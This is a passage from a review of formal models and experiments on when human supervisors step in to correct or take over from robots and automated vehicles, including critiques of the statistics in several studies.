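| Step in when the motion fits a failure better than a detection (x above 1) | 16.8 | 12.7 | 17.9 |
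| Step in at the best criterion (x above 1.69) | 12.4 | 3.6 | 15.6 |
| Always know which vehicles have failed | 20 | 0 | 10 |

The supervisor with the best achievable score lets more than a third of the failures end in a crash. A more vigilant supervisor would score worse under these rules, though someone who reviewed only the crashes might call the best one negligent. With a d′ of 1, a supervisor using the best criterion catches fewer than 4 of the 20 failures and receives a penalty of 19.3, hardly better than not watching at all.

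When two vehicles are heading for the same obstacle, removing it protects both, so less evidence is needed about each vehicle to justify intervening. If the vehicles detect obstacles independently and look equally suspicious, removing the obstacle is worthwhile once each has a 25% chance of having missed it, which requires a likelihood ratio of only 1.33 for each.

In laboratory tasks, people shift their criteria in the direction that is optimal under the theory. They become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare or false alarms carry a large penalty.

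### When the evidence arrives

The basic theory does not account for time. It assumes that a supervisor forms one impression and makes one decision, but a supervisor watching a robot approach an obstacle can look for a little longer before deciding.

The robot in the earlier worked example travels at 3 units per second and must start turning at least 3 units from a wide obstacle to avoid it. If it turns only at that limit, it moves the same way up to that point whether or not it has seen the obstacle. The likelihood ratio stays at 1 and the chance of failure stays at 20%, so the supervisor should wait. Past the limit, a robot that has seen the obstacle curves away, while one that has not drives straight on. The second robot can no longer steer clear, but it is still a second away from crashing, so the supervisor can prevent the crash by removing the obstacle. An ideal supervisor in this game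 would therefore wait until the robot has passed the last point where it could turn in time before intervening.

This requires quick reactions. A supervisor who needs 1.5 seconds to decide and click has to commit when the robot is 4.5 units away, before its motion shows whether it will fail. If the chance of failure is 20% and a removal is penalized half as much as a crash, the best policy is never to step in. This changes if robots start turning at 5 units, because by 4.5 units a working robot has turned nearly 10 degrees and one still driving straight looks suspicious.

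The likelihoods come from the supervisor's mental model, so someone who thinks the robot needs 4 units to turn will treat a straight path at 3.5 units as near-proof of failure, even if they know the penalties and the failure rate exactly. Oblique approaches are one way to tell a mistaken belief from deliberate caution. Another could be to change the number of points lost in a crash, which should move the supervisor's threshold without changing how they think the robot turns.

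### Comparing the robot's action with one's own

Suppose a household robot is moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. A person watching is likely to stop it, and less likely to do so if the jar is plastic. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, use this example to introduce a model in which people step in when their own action would be considerably better than what they expect the robot to do. For a situation s in which the person would take action a, the probability of an intervention is

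P(intervene) = Φ( Q(s,a) − E[Q(s,a′)] − c ).

Q is the value of an action, including everything that follows from it. The person has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, a′, so the second term averages over the actions they expect, given their mental model of the robot. The effort of intervening is c. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%. This is called a *probit* model. The full version also averages over the actions the person might choose, with better ones more probable.

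In the jar example, suppose the person could guide the arm past safely, with a value of 0, and thinks the robot has a 30% chance of hitting the jar. Breaking the glass jar has a value of −10, knocking over the plastic one has a value of −1, and the effort of taking over subtracts 1 from the value of intervening. For glass, the robot's expected value is −3, and the probability of an intervention is Φ(3 − 1), or 98%. For plastic, it is Φ(0.3 − 1), or 24%, even though the person's picture of the robot is the same. If they thought the robot had only a 5% chance of hitting the glass jar, the probability of an intervention would drop to 31%.

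The model is close to signal detection theory, except that the chance of intervening rises gradually around the threshold. In the obstacle game, removing the obstacle has a value of −0.5, and leaving it has a value of minus the probability of a crash. If removing it takes no effort, the supervisor has a 50% chance of stepping in when the probability of a crash is 0.5, which is the same threshold as before. If the effort were a tenth as bad as a crash, that point would move to 0.6.

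Korkmaz and Bıyık built the model to train robots. They argue that a person also gives the robot information by choosing not to step in, because this shows that its actions were good enough. The training method adjusts two neural networks together, one for the robot's behaviour and one for the person's mental model of it, until they reproduce both the interventions and the periods without any. It needs no reward values because the researchers assume that people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability, so differences in value equal differences in the logarithms of those probabilities.

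In the simulations, c is hard to interpret as a measure of effort because the researchers tuned it so that simulated people intervened in less than 30% of time steps, and also widened the normal distribution to suit each task. For opening a drawer, they set c to 60 and the standard deviation to 75. With these settings, a simulated person who expects the robot to do exactly as well as they would has a 21% chance of taking over at each time step.

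Ten participants supervised a robot arm that was trying to push an octagonal block through a matching hole, after watching it make three attempts. They intervened around 30–40% of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than a rule that always predicted no intervention, and better than an ordinary neural network trained on the earlier rounds. This is some evidence that the model can predict interventions in one task, but not necessarily that it describes how the participants decided.

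The formula is also based only on the present situation. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that it cannot represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will fail in a way that is easy to correct.

### Evidence that builds up

Research on driving has a longer history of modelling *when* people act. In an *evidence accumulation* model, a person adds up noisy evidence over time and responds when the total reaches a boundary. The usual equation is

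dD = v dt + σ dW,

where D is the accumulated evidence, v is the *drift* (the average rate at which evidence comes in) and σ dW is random noise. The boundary represents caution. The starting point can represent what the person expected beforehand.

Suppose a supervisor adds up evidence of danger over time, without noise, and intervenes when the total reaches 1. The supervisor would intervene after half a second with a robot whose behaviour supplies evidence at a rate of 2 per second, and after two seconds with a robot that supplies 0.5 per second. A supervisor who reacted only to the strength of the evidence at each moment, with a threshold of 0.6, would intervene immediately with the first robot and never with the second. Accumulation therefore allows a long series of slightly odd movements to cause an intervention when no single movement would.

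For braking, the evidence is usually *looming*, the rate at which the image of the car ahead expands on the driver's eye. Gustav Markkula's 2014 model accumulated looming and reproduced how drivers braked behind slowing vehicles, but it braked too early behind stationary ones. Markkula and colleagues later found that drivers in real rear-end crashes and near-crashes braked sooner when looming grew faster, rather than after a fixed delay.

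*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply such models to drivers and pedestrians. Seven compared accumulation with a fixed perceptual threshold. Five of these favoured accumulation, and one, on pedestrians, favoured the threshold. The five are not fully independent, since two use the same dataset and the other three share an author. It is also unclear whether the boundary falls as time runs out, which would represent growing urgency. Some studies found that a falling boundary improved the fit, while others of similar tasks found that a fixed boundary fit just as well.

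Two findings in the review seem particularly relevant to a supervisor with several robots. Svärd and colleagues' model fitted real crashes and near-crashes better when looming accumulated more slowly while the driver was looking away from the road. Ma and colleagues found that mental load on pedestrians was best modelled as a weaker response to the evidence, and brain recordings supported this. If supervisors are similar, a busy supervisor who is paying little attention to a robot still accumulates evidence for intervening, but more slowly. However, each finding rests on a single publication.

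In models with only one possible response, such as braking, moving the starting point closer to the boundary has the same effect as lowering the boundary. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the timing of interventions alone whether a supervisor expected trouble or needed little evidence to intervene.

### Surprise

Measuring a response time requires knowing when to start the clock. This is easy when a light comes on in a laboratory, but a car that fails to give way may have been in view for some time. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes starting the clock at the first evidence that violates the person's expectations. The response then results from the gradual accumulation of surprising evidence that the person needs to act.

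Engström, Liu and colleagues, in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, applied this idea to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes recorded in ordinary driving. For each one, annotators marked when the first surprising evidence appeared and when it had become clear that the car ahead was closing. The interval between these is the *ramp-up time*. The drivers' response times fitted the line

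response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time,

in seconds. A conflict that becomes clear in half a second should therefore draw a response after about 0.87 seconds, and one that takes two seconds should draw it after about 1.57. The correlation was moderate, at 0.55. The same line then explained 62% of the variation in average response times across four simulator studies, where the averages ran from about 1 second to more than 3. A single "human reaction time" could not have explained any of it. Bontje and colleagues note that this is indirect support for accumulation, because the researchers fitted their accumulator only to response times that the line itself had generated.

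Supervisors start processing evidence of danger at different moments, depending on when the robot's behavior departs from what they expected. A robot still driving straight at 3.9 units from a wall surprises a supervisor who expected it to turn at 4 units, but not one who knows it can wait until 3. An engineer who timed both from the moment the robot passed 4 units would record the first as faster, even though they may process evidence at the same speed.

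### What waiting can reveal

Drivers sometimes see a hazard but do not act immediately. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes a pattern of stimulus, wait and response, in which the wait depends on the time available and the driver's uncertainty.

An experiment by Li, Rakotonirainy and Yan suggests why waiting can help. In a simulator, an oncoming car crossed into the driver's lane and kept going to the driver's right. Drivers who swerved left took 3.38 seconds on average to start steering, and all of them avoided a collision. Those who swerved right started after 1.41 seconds and typically crashed. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) warn that concluding the quick drivers panicked would be hindsight, because a driver could not know that the car would keep going. If it had turned back into its own lane, swerving right might have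 been the better choice.

In their own simulator study, Johnson and colleagues had each participant face one conflict with an oncoming car, which followed one of three paths. Drivers reliably took an escape route when it was fairly clear that one would stay open. When the car's path left this uncertain, they were less decisive and usually collided. Waiting to see what the car will do helps only if the driver finds out in time to act. A robot supervisor has a somewhat easier task, since stopping a robot usually works whichever way it was going to turn.

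### Letting the robot try again

A robot arm that has failed twice to put a block in a hole may succeed on the third attempt, so the supervisor has to decide how many attempts to allow. *When Bayesians take over*, by Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, models how a parent makes much the same decision when a child is struggling to get dressed.

The parent does not know the child's chance of succeeding at each attempt, and represents it by a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The best estimate is m = α/(α + β), and each failure adds 1 to β, which lowers m. Letting the child succeed alone brings a reward, r_success, that includes what the child learns. Taking over brings a smaller reward, r_takeover, and each further attempt costs r_c in time and frustration. The value of the situation is the better of the two options:

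V(β) = max { −r_c + m·r_success + (1 − m)·V(β + 1), r_takeover }.

The parent solves this by working backwards from a point by which they would surely have taken over. Since m only falls as failures mount, the parent can use a simpler rule and allow another attempt as long as m × (r_success − r_takeover) is at least r_c.

Suppose the extra reward for independent success is 1 and an attempt costs 0.15. A parent who starts with α = β = 1 expects a 50% chance of success and takes over after five failures. If the extra reward doubles, the parent takes over after twelve. With the original reward, a parent who starts with α = β = 2 also expects 50%, but bases this estimate on more experience and takes over after ten failures. By this reasoning, a supervisor who knows a robot well should be slower to give up on it than a newcomer with the same opinion of its abilities.

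To test the model, the researchers asked 60 parents to sit beside their four- or five-year-olds while the children put on unfamiliar hockey clothes, a task with 11 steps. Half of the parents had read a note explaining that dressing teaches skills such as problem-solving. Parents took over more on harder steps and when they thought the child was less capable. They took over less if they had read the note. Difficulty made a clear difference only among parents with a low opinion of the child's skill.

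With two fitted parameters, the model reproduced this pattern, and versions that left out either the parents' beliefs or the difficulty of the steps did not. However, parents rated their child's skill after the dressing was over, so some may have given a low rating because they had taken over. The fitted reward for learning was also 20 times the reward for finishing the step, which is hard to take literally.

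For robots, the model's largest omission is danger, because a failed attempt wastes time but breaks nothing. If each attempt also carries a 1% chance of damage worth 20 times the extra reward for success, the penalty for trying again rises from 0.15 to 0.35, and the parent with α = β = 1 takes over after the first failure instead of the fifth. Learning may also be a reason to take over rather than wait. A supervisor has reason to wait if the robot improves by recovering from its own mistakes, but robots trained with methods such as HG-DAgger learn from takeovers, which makes a takeover more valuable.

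### Where the predictions differ

The table sets out how each model responds to four changes, using the numbers from the examples above.

| | Rarer failures | Costlier crash | More effortful takeover | Less predictable robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signal detection** | More evidence needed: ratio of 19, up from 4, if failures fall to 5% | Less evidence needed: 1.33 if the cost of a crash doubles | More evidence needed: 12 if a removal costs three-quarters of a crash | Supervisor relies more on failure rate and costs |
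| **MILE** | Fewer interventions: 31%, down from 98%, if the chance of hitting the glass jar falls to 5% | More interventions: 98% for glass, 24% for plastic | Fewer interventions: 50%, down from 98%, if c rises from 1 to 3 | No change unless the expected outcome gets worse |
| **Accumulation and surprise** | Depends on how one measures surprise | Earlier, if the modeller lowers the boundary | Later, if the modeller raises the boundary | Usually later and more variable |
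| **Parental takeover** | Later | No crashes in the model | Later | Earlier, if the supervisor starts with a less certain estimate |

The theories disagree most about rare failures. A supervisor who waits until failure is more likely than not will need more evidence when failures are rare. But rarer events are also more surprising. By a common measure of surprise, the negative logarithm of an event's probability, a failure that happens 20% of the time carries 2.3 bits and one that happens 5% of the time carries 4.3. A supervisor who accumulates surprise measured this way would react sooner to the rarer failure. The surprise framework allows several measures, so its prediction depends on which one is used.

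How a harder takeover affects supervisors depends on why it is harder. If taking over is tiring or expensive, they should do it less readily, as MILE implies. If it is slow, they have to start earlier and on weaker evidence, or accept that they will often be too late. A remote operator who needs several seconds to gain control has both problems, which a single effort cost c cannot represent.

Supervisors may intervene more or less often when a robot is unpredictable, depending on the stakes. In the obstacle game, when sensitivity falls from 2 to 1, the best response is to intervene less, because the robot's motion rarely provides enough evidence of danger to outweigh the low failure rate. If a crash cost ten times as much as a removal, the same fall in sensitivity would raise unneeded interventions from 28% to 62% of the encounters in which the robot had seen the obstacle. Supervisors might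 therefore intervene less often with an erratic delivery robot than with a predictable one on an empty pavement, but far more often beside a busy road.

### Models fitted to people and models assumed in training

The optimal criterion in signal detection theory describes what a supervisor should do, but the calculations above do not show that any supervisor does it. Researchers have fitted the parental model to the choices of parents, not robot supervisors. Accumulation models are supported by the most human data, but those data come from people controlling their own cars or crossing roads. Bontje and colleagues deliberately excluded takeovers from automated vehicles from their review. Half of the publications they reviewed fitted a single set of parameters to all participants' combined data, and those parameters may not describe any individual driver.

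Researchers often train robots with such a model in place of a person, because real supervisors are slow and expensive. The simulated people in the MILE experiments stepped in according to the probit formula, so the robots' success with them is not evidence that real people follow it. In another common rule, from Luo and colleagues, the simulated person steps in when the robot's action is much worse than a reference controller's. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) object in *Q-OIL* that both rules depend only on the present moment, whereas the eight people they recorded tended to take over after the robot's progress had stalled. An impatient simulated supervisor corrects the robot during training at points where a real one would still be waiting to see whether it recovered.

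## Experiments on when people step in

Six studies recorded when real people stepped in. In two, a vehicle hit something if the person waited too long. In the other four, the worst outcome was a misplaced block, a dropped object or time wasted in a tunnel. The studies examined factors on which the theories differ, such as how often the robot fails, what the supervisor expects of it, and how long it has been stuck.

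### Robots that turn where the supervisor expects

McPherson and colleagues recruited 12 people aged 18 to 29 for their obstacle game. After the practice drive, participants watched scenes of a robot driving towards an obstacle and chose when to intervene. The researchers used these choices to fit a safe set to each person. Participants then supervised three kinds of team. *Standard* robots turned away from a detected obstacle only at their true limit. *Learned* robots turned at the boundary fitted to that participant. *Conservative* robots treated every obstacle as twice its real size, so they stayed well clear of it regardless of who was supervising.

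The table shows the results for the 11 people whom the researchers analysed.

| Team | Mean unneeded interventions per trial | Compared with the standard team | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned | 7.31 | 58% | 55% |
| Conservative | 4.68 | 37% | 29% |

The predictions came from the 440 interventions that participants made while watching the single robot. A standard robot that had detected the obstacle would still have driven through 397 of the positions where they intervened, and each one could have prompted an unneeded intervention. A conservative robot would have driven through 115. For the learned robots, the number is about half of the 440 by design, because the fitted boundary runs through the average of each person's interventions.

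The model did well for such a simple one, though it predicted too few unneeded interventions for the conservative team. Some unneeded interventions may be unrelated to how close robots come to obstacles. If about 1.5 per trial happen whatever the robots do, the predictions for all three teams come within 0.3 of the observed averages. This is only a plausible guess, since there are just three averages to explain.

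Participants made significantly fewer unneeded interventions with the learned and conservative teams than with the standard team (p = 0.033 and p < 0.01, respectively). The difference between the learned and conservative teams was not significant, and the average favoured the conservative team. The experiment is therefore good evidence that robots should turn earlier than they need to, but it gives no evidence that fitting the turn to the individual works better than a generic wide margin. The learned robots were at a disadvantage because they turned exactly at the fitted boundary, without the buffer that the theory recommends. But a buffer would have lengthened their detours, and their main advantage over the conservative robots was a shorter path around obstacles, which they took for nine of the 11 participants.

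Participants did not report significantly more trust in the learned team than in the standard one (p = 0.21), nor did they significantly prefer it to the conservative one (p = 0.8). McPherson and colleagues suspect that people cared more about being able to read the robots' behaviour than about short detours. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed all but large differences.

The researchers also counted collisions, but used them only in the score shown to participants and published no results for them. The paper therefore doesn't show whether supervisors missed more or fewer real failures with the learned robots. This matters because unneeded interventions could fall for two reasons. When robots turn early, supervisors can more easily tell which ones have failed to detect an obstacle, which should reduce both unneeded interventions and missed failures. But well-behaved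 robots could also make supervisors less willing to intervene at all, which would increase missed failures.

The study excluded anyone whose fitted safe set was not conservative, which makes it even harder to learn about misses. This is presumably why 12 recruits became 11. Even among the 440 interventions used for the predictions, 43 came when turning could no longer have saved the robot.

### Drivers who saw the object and waited

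Misses are much better documented for people supervising a car from the driver's seat. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable but imperfect self-driving car. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) uses recordings of 76 of these drivers to time each driver's actions.

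Each driver spent 30 minutes following another car at up to 70 km/h, while a safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation. A stationary object, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car, then came into view about 11 seconds ahead. The car in front soon hid it again, then swerved out of the lane, leaving the driver about three seconds to act. The automated car neither braked nor gave a warning.

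Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object, although all but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and only about half began to steer. Before the drive, the researchers had told all the drivers that the car could not handle some situations, such as objects in the lane. Yet 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

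After the encounter, the drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to deal with it. Forty-six reported high trust and 26 reported low trust, and all 21 who crashed were in the high-trust group. The two groups showed surprise at about the same time, roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the object. But the low-trust drivers began steering with a median of 1.9 seconds left, compared with 1.1 for the high-trust drivers. The high-trust drivers seem to have noticed the object just as early but not to have concluded that they had to act.

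However, the drivers rated their trust only after the encounter, and someone who has just hit an inflatable car has an obvious reason to say they trusted the automation. Of the 46 high-trust drivers, 25 avoided the object, and they steered only slightly later than the low-trust drivers. Most of the difference in steering time therefore came from the high-trust drivers who crashed, and Pipkorn and colleagues treated drivers who never steered as having steered at the moment of impact.

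Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it. Steering times also did not differ significantly in the 60-driver experiment that compared the two conditions directly. The kind of object made little difference to the number of crashes, although drivers showed surprise about two seconds earlier when the object was a car.

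The setting may have encouraged people to wait, because the track had no other traffic, a test leader sat in the back, and participants knew they were in a study. Some may have assumed that nobody would let them drive into anything dangerous. But even if the setting raised the crash rate, the experiment shows that people can watch a hazard approach and still not act. Similarly, a supervisor who detects danger may still not intervene if they believe the robot has detected it too.

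### A robot's record and the timing of corrections

If people wait because they expect the robot to succeed, they should presumably wait longer with one that has usually succeeded. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested this with 60 people and a robot arm meant to place coloured shapes in matching holes. Each participant watched 64 attempts and could take hold of the arm and guide it at any time. Without correction, a *competent* robot would have succeeded 48 times and an *incompetent* one 16 times. In half of the failures, the robot would have put the shape in a hole of the wrong colour, and in the rest it would have missed the holes.

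The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more for each success. The robot actually followed fixed paths, and everyone received the full bonus.

People corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one, contrary to the researchers' prediction. When the arm moved in the usual efficient way, the first correction came after an average of 13.5 seconds for the competent robot and 14.3 seconds for the incompetent one. At that point, the competent robot had 14% of its path left and the incompetent one had 5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and step in at any sign that it might fall short, but give an incompetent robot the "benefit of the doubt" until it is clearly about to fail.

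This result is hard to explain with signal detection theory. If mistakes are equally bad with both robots, a supervisor should need nine times as much evidence to correct a robot that fails a quarter of the time as one that fails three-quarters of the time. People should therefore have waited longer with the competent robot. The result fits the surprise theories better, since a failure by the competent robot carries 2 bits of surprise and one by the incompetent robot only 0.4.

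Effort could also explain the timing. People corrected the incompetent robot about 47 times each and the competent one about 18 times. After a few dozen corrections, they may have learned that it was easiest to nudge the arm when it had almost reached the board. The p-values are also too small, because the analysis treated 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this.

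### A problem with the reported error rates

In the paper's best-known result, which concerns errors rather than timing, people left 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures uncorrected but only 2.8% of the competent robot's. They also needlessly corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's successes, compared with 2.0% of the incompetent robot's. The researchers had predicted the opposite in both cases. The paper gives no standardised effect sizes, but its means and standard deviations imply a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations for missed corrections and 0.6 for unneeded ones.

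However, the figures for missed corrections are inconsistent with another measure in the same paper, the share of uncorrected attempts that were failures. Readers can calculate this share from the number of failures people missed, because the number of planned failures is known. The table compares the reported and calculated figures.

| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures left uncorrected, as reported | 11.3% | 2.8% |
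| Uncorrected attempts that were failures, as reported | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Uncorrected attempts that were failures, calculated from the first row | 26% | 1% |
| Uncorrected attempts that were failures, calculated as if the labels of the first two rows were swapped | 11% | 3% |

The incompetent robot had 48 planned failures and 16 planned successes. If people missed 11.3% of the failures, or about 5.4 each, then at least a quarter of the uncorrected attempts should have been failures, rather than 4.1%. If they instead missed 4.1% of the failures, or about two each, then about 11% of the uncorrected attempts were failures, which is almost exactly the 11.3% that the paper gives for missed corrections. The competent robot's figures also match if the labels are swapped.

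The number of corrections supports the same conclusion. The 30 people supervising the incompetent robot made 1,411 corrections, and the robot's planned failures totaled 1,440 across the group. If these people had missed 11.3% of the failures, more than 130 of their corrections would have been of successful attempts, which is over a quarter of the successes rather than 2.0%.

The paper's labels for the two measures therefore appear to be swapped. If so, people missed a *larger* share of the competent robot's failures (7.1% versus 4.1%), as the researchers originally predicted. This difference was small and no longer significant once the researchers left out the first four attempts. Based on the counts, people also seem to have needlessly corrected about 6% of each robot's successes, although this estimate is rougher. The claim that people are too lenient with bad robots and too strict with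 good ones deserves little weight unless the researchers can explain the figures. The timing result does not depend on these labels.

### What in the movement predicts a correction

The same experiment tested whether *legible* motion helps supervisors. A legible movement exaggerates its direction so that an observer can quickly tell where the arm is going. The experiment also included predictable movements, which took the efficient route, and illegible movements, which first headed for the wrong hole. Legible motion did not significantly improve people's accuracy, and there was no evidence that it led them to step in earlier. But there were only ten people for each combination of competence and motion, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

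People corrected the competent robot earlier than the less competent one when the movements were legible or predictable, but the researchers found no such difference for illegible movements. This makes sense, because people can't hold a robot to a higher standard until they can tell where its arm is going.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) looked for the features of movement that lead to a correction in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*. They used 7,435 attempts at the shape-placing task, during which 120 supervisors made 3,585 corrections. They describe these data as coming from the earlier study, so the two sets probably overlap and are not independent evidence.

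The researchers trained a neural network to predict, at each moment, whether a person would already have corrected the arm. It received seven measures of the movement:

- how well the arm's direction matched a smooth route to the goal;
- how far its position was from that route;
- whether it was heading straight for the goal;
- how steadily it kept its direction;
- how clearly the movement revealed the goal;
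- the distance left;
- how efficient the path was.

This network predicted corrections better than one that received only efficiency, the measure that many robot-learning methods use to explain corrections. No single feature was essential, but leaving out either efficiency or whether the arm was heading straight for the goal made predictions worse for corrections in the later part of the movement. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved most of the predictions. A supervisor apparently attends more to whether the arm is moving as it should than to how far it still has to go.

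Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald conclude that people's decisions depend on the history of the movement as well as its present state. This is plausible, but their comparison doesn't test it, because both networks received the history. A direct test would compare a network given the history with one given only the present state. The input also included the robot's whole planned path, even the part it never travelled after a correction, so the network may have used information that the person didn't have. Because the researchers divided the data by attempt rather than by person, the results don't show how well the network would predict a new supervisor's decisions.

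Many of the corrections came very near the end of the movement. These were the hardest to detect because the movement gave little time to anticipate them. A robot designed to prevent corrections would therefore have the least warning in the most common cases.

### Stepping in when progress stalls

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested more directly whether history matters. They recorded eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, as each supervised a simulated arm learning three manipulation tasks. The person was in control for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 time steps recorded.

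The researchers trained a separate reference controller to do each task well, which gave them a value, V, for the robot's situation at each step. V is close to 1 when the robot is about to succeed and falls as success gets further away. They used it to compare two explanations for an intervention. If people react to bad actions, the robot's action just before a takeover should fall further short of the best available action than usual. If they react to poor progress, V should have risen less than usual, or fallen, over the steps before the takeover.

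The robot's actions were about equally good whether or not people stepped in. Progress was lower before takeovers, and this was true for every participant and task. The researchers turned the finding into a rule for simulated supervisors:

P(intervene) = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise.

The rule fit the data from all participants and tasks together best with a window, k, of nine steps and a threshold, δ, of −0.158. The chance of an intervention was 0.599 below the threshold and 0.377 above it, so poor progress makes an intervention more likely but is far from the only reason for one.

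Because the threshold is negative, the rule detects setbacks rather than stalls. V is roughly 0.99 to the power of the number of steps still needed, so a robot that is 30 steps from success has a V of about 0.74. If it stays there for nine steps, V does not change and the condition is not met. The condition is met only if the robot falls back to about 54 steps from success, as it might after dropping the object. The recordings show both plateaus and falls in V before takeovers, but the fitted rule mainly captures the falls.

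The researchers then used data that they had kept aside to test whether the rule could predict when people intervened.

| Rule | Share of interventions it caught | Share of its predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Poor recent progress | 61% | 17.5% |
| Bad present action | 45% | 11.4% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8% | 8.4% |

The progress rule was clearly the best of the three, but it was still wrong more than four times out of five when it predicted an intervention. It may be more useful for comparing training methods, which it could do without being right about individual moments. When the researchers ranked six methods by how well robots learned from simulated supervisors, the progress rule gave the same order as an experiment with four real people.

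Participants may also have intervened after poor progress because they were told to. The researchers asked them to step in when they judged that the robot was unsuccessful or making too little progress. A fairer test would ask participants only to help the robot succeed, or ask some of them to prevent bad actions. The tasks also involved no danger, so the recordings cannot show whether people would wait for a setback if the robot were about to hit someone.

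### How good the corrections were

The value of an intervention also depends on what the supervisor does after stepping in. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored people's actions by comparing how long the robot would need to finish after each action with how long it would need after the best one. A score of 1 is ideal, and higher scores are worse. People's actions averaged 3.16 during interventions, compared with 1.91 during full demonstrations of the task.

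About 30% of the interventions left the robot further from success than it was when the person took over, and 83% made slower progress than the reference controller would have. The person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

These scores are somewhat harsh because they treat the reference controller's way of doing the task as the standard. A person who grasps an object from the left when the controller prefers the right may lose points for a good plan. People also take over in difficult positions they did not create, whereas a demonstration starts from the beginning of the task. Still, the scores are a reason not to assume that an intervention succeeds just because it was needed.

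Trying harder doesn't seem to improve precision much. In the shape-placing experiment, people who pushed the arm with more force were only slightly more precise, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.18.

### What experience changes

Someone who has never seen a robot free itself from a narrow tunnel has little reason to wait for it to do so. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied how operators' expertise affects when they intervene, using a simulator of a tracked robot exploring unknown tunnels. They recruited 27 staff and students at the Australian science agency CSIRO and Monash University. Eleven were novices, 11 had some experience of robotics or AI, and five had substantial experience.

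Each participant watched four recorded runs and could intervene once in each by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to, after which the run ended. Everyone saw the same movement until they stepped in, so differences in timing had to come from the participants. In three of the runs the robot eventually got stuck, for example in a narrow tunnel or near an obstacle after a steep slope. In the fourth, it went back along a tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a new one. The researchers defined the moment of failure as ten seconds after the robot got stuck at a chosen point.

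Novices stepped in significantly earlier than both of the other groups. They cited visible signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall. More experienced participants gave the robot time to recover. One of them said after stepping in that the robot would probably have recovered if they had been more patient. Another participant had a rule of waiting 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved its problem in that time.

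The model of parental takeover predicts this result for people who already know a robot well. But the researchers could not assign experience at random, so experienced participants may differ from novices in other ways. The study also had only five experienced participants.

The statistics make the difference look more certain than it is. The reported test has 96 degrees of freedom, the number you get by treating the 108 interventions as if they came from 108 people, when 27 people made four each. Comparing three groups of people would leave 24. If someone who is impatient in one tunnel is also impatient in the next, their four interventions add much less evidence than one intervention from each of four people would.

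To find out whether the interventions helped, Jiang and colleagues continued each run in simulation from the point where the person had stepped in. The robot explored significantly more of the tunnels than it did alone after interventions by the two more experienced groups, but novices' interventions produced no significant improvement. Experienced participants were also better at pointing the robot away from where it was in trouble, whereas novices sometimes sent it into the narrow tunnel where it would get stuck.

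In the run where the robot chose the wrong tunnel, it did better alone than with human help. It made good progress for most of that run and went wrong only near the end, and few participants noticed the mistake. Participants could intervene only once per run, which made early interventions especially harmful here. Someone who had already stepped in could not correct the late mistake, although a real supervisor could have.

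Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Among the 19 participants who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced participants 6.8 and those in between only 4.2. Most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help, and this preference was strongest among novices. Novices who are as confident as experts may see no need for advice on when to help, so they might accept a request from the robot more readily.

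### Can a fixed threshold explain the timing?

The simplest theory of intervention is that a person steps in whenever some quantity reaches a fixed level. Whether this works depends on the quantity and on what can go wrong.

For collisions, a threshold based only on what the supervisor can see does not explain when people step in. The drivers on the test track all approached the same kind of hazard with about the same time to act, yet some steered almost two seconds before reaching it and others never steered. A threshold on time to collision could explain this only if it differed from driver to driver. A threshold on *perceived* danger can explain it more naturally, because drivers with the same threshold could still act differently. Two seconds from the object, a driver who is sure that the car will brake sees little danger, while one who doubts it sees a lot.

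The safe-set experiment also gives limited support to the idea that people intervene when perceived danger passes a threshold. A boundary fitted to each person predicted fairly well how unneeded interventions would change when the robots turned earlier. But participants supervised all the teams in one session, and every team overlooked obstacles equally often. So the experiment did not test whether the boundary would move after several crashes or after half an hour without problems.

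The method used to fit the boundary has another weakness when people trust a robot too much, because it uses only interventions. A driver who watches a car hit an object without touching the wheel leaves the estimate unchanged. Fitting a safe set to the 76 drivers this way would therefore make the group seem more cautious than it was. To avoid this, the method would also have to count the dangerous moments when people did nothing.

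Tasks in which people judge slow progress require a different kind of threshold. A robot stuck against a wall looks the same after one second as after ten, so its present position and heading cannot explain why a person steps in at ten. The supervisor must be keeping track of time, or of how little has changed. A fixed waiting time does not fit well either, because in the tunnel experiment the timing of interventions relative to the point of failure differed significantly between the four runs and between novices and the others.

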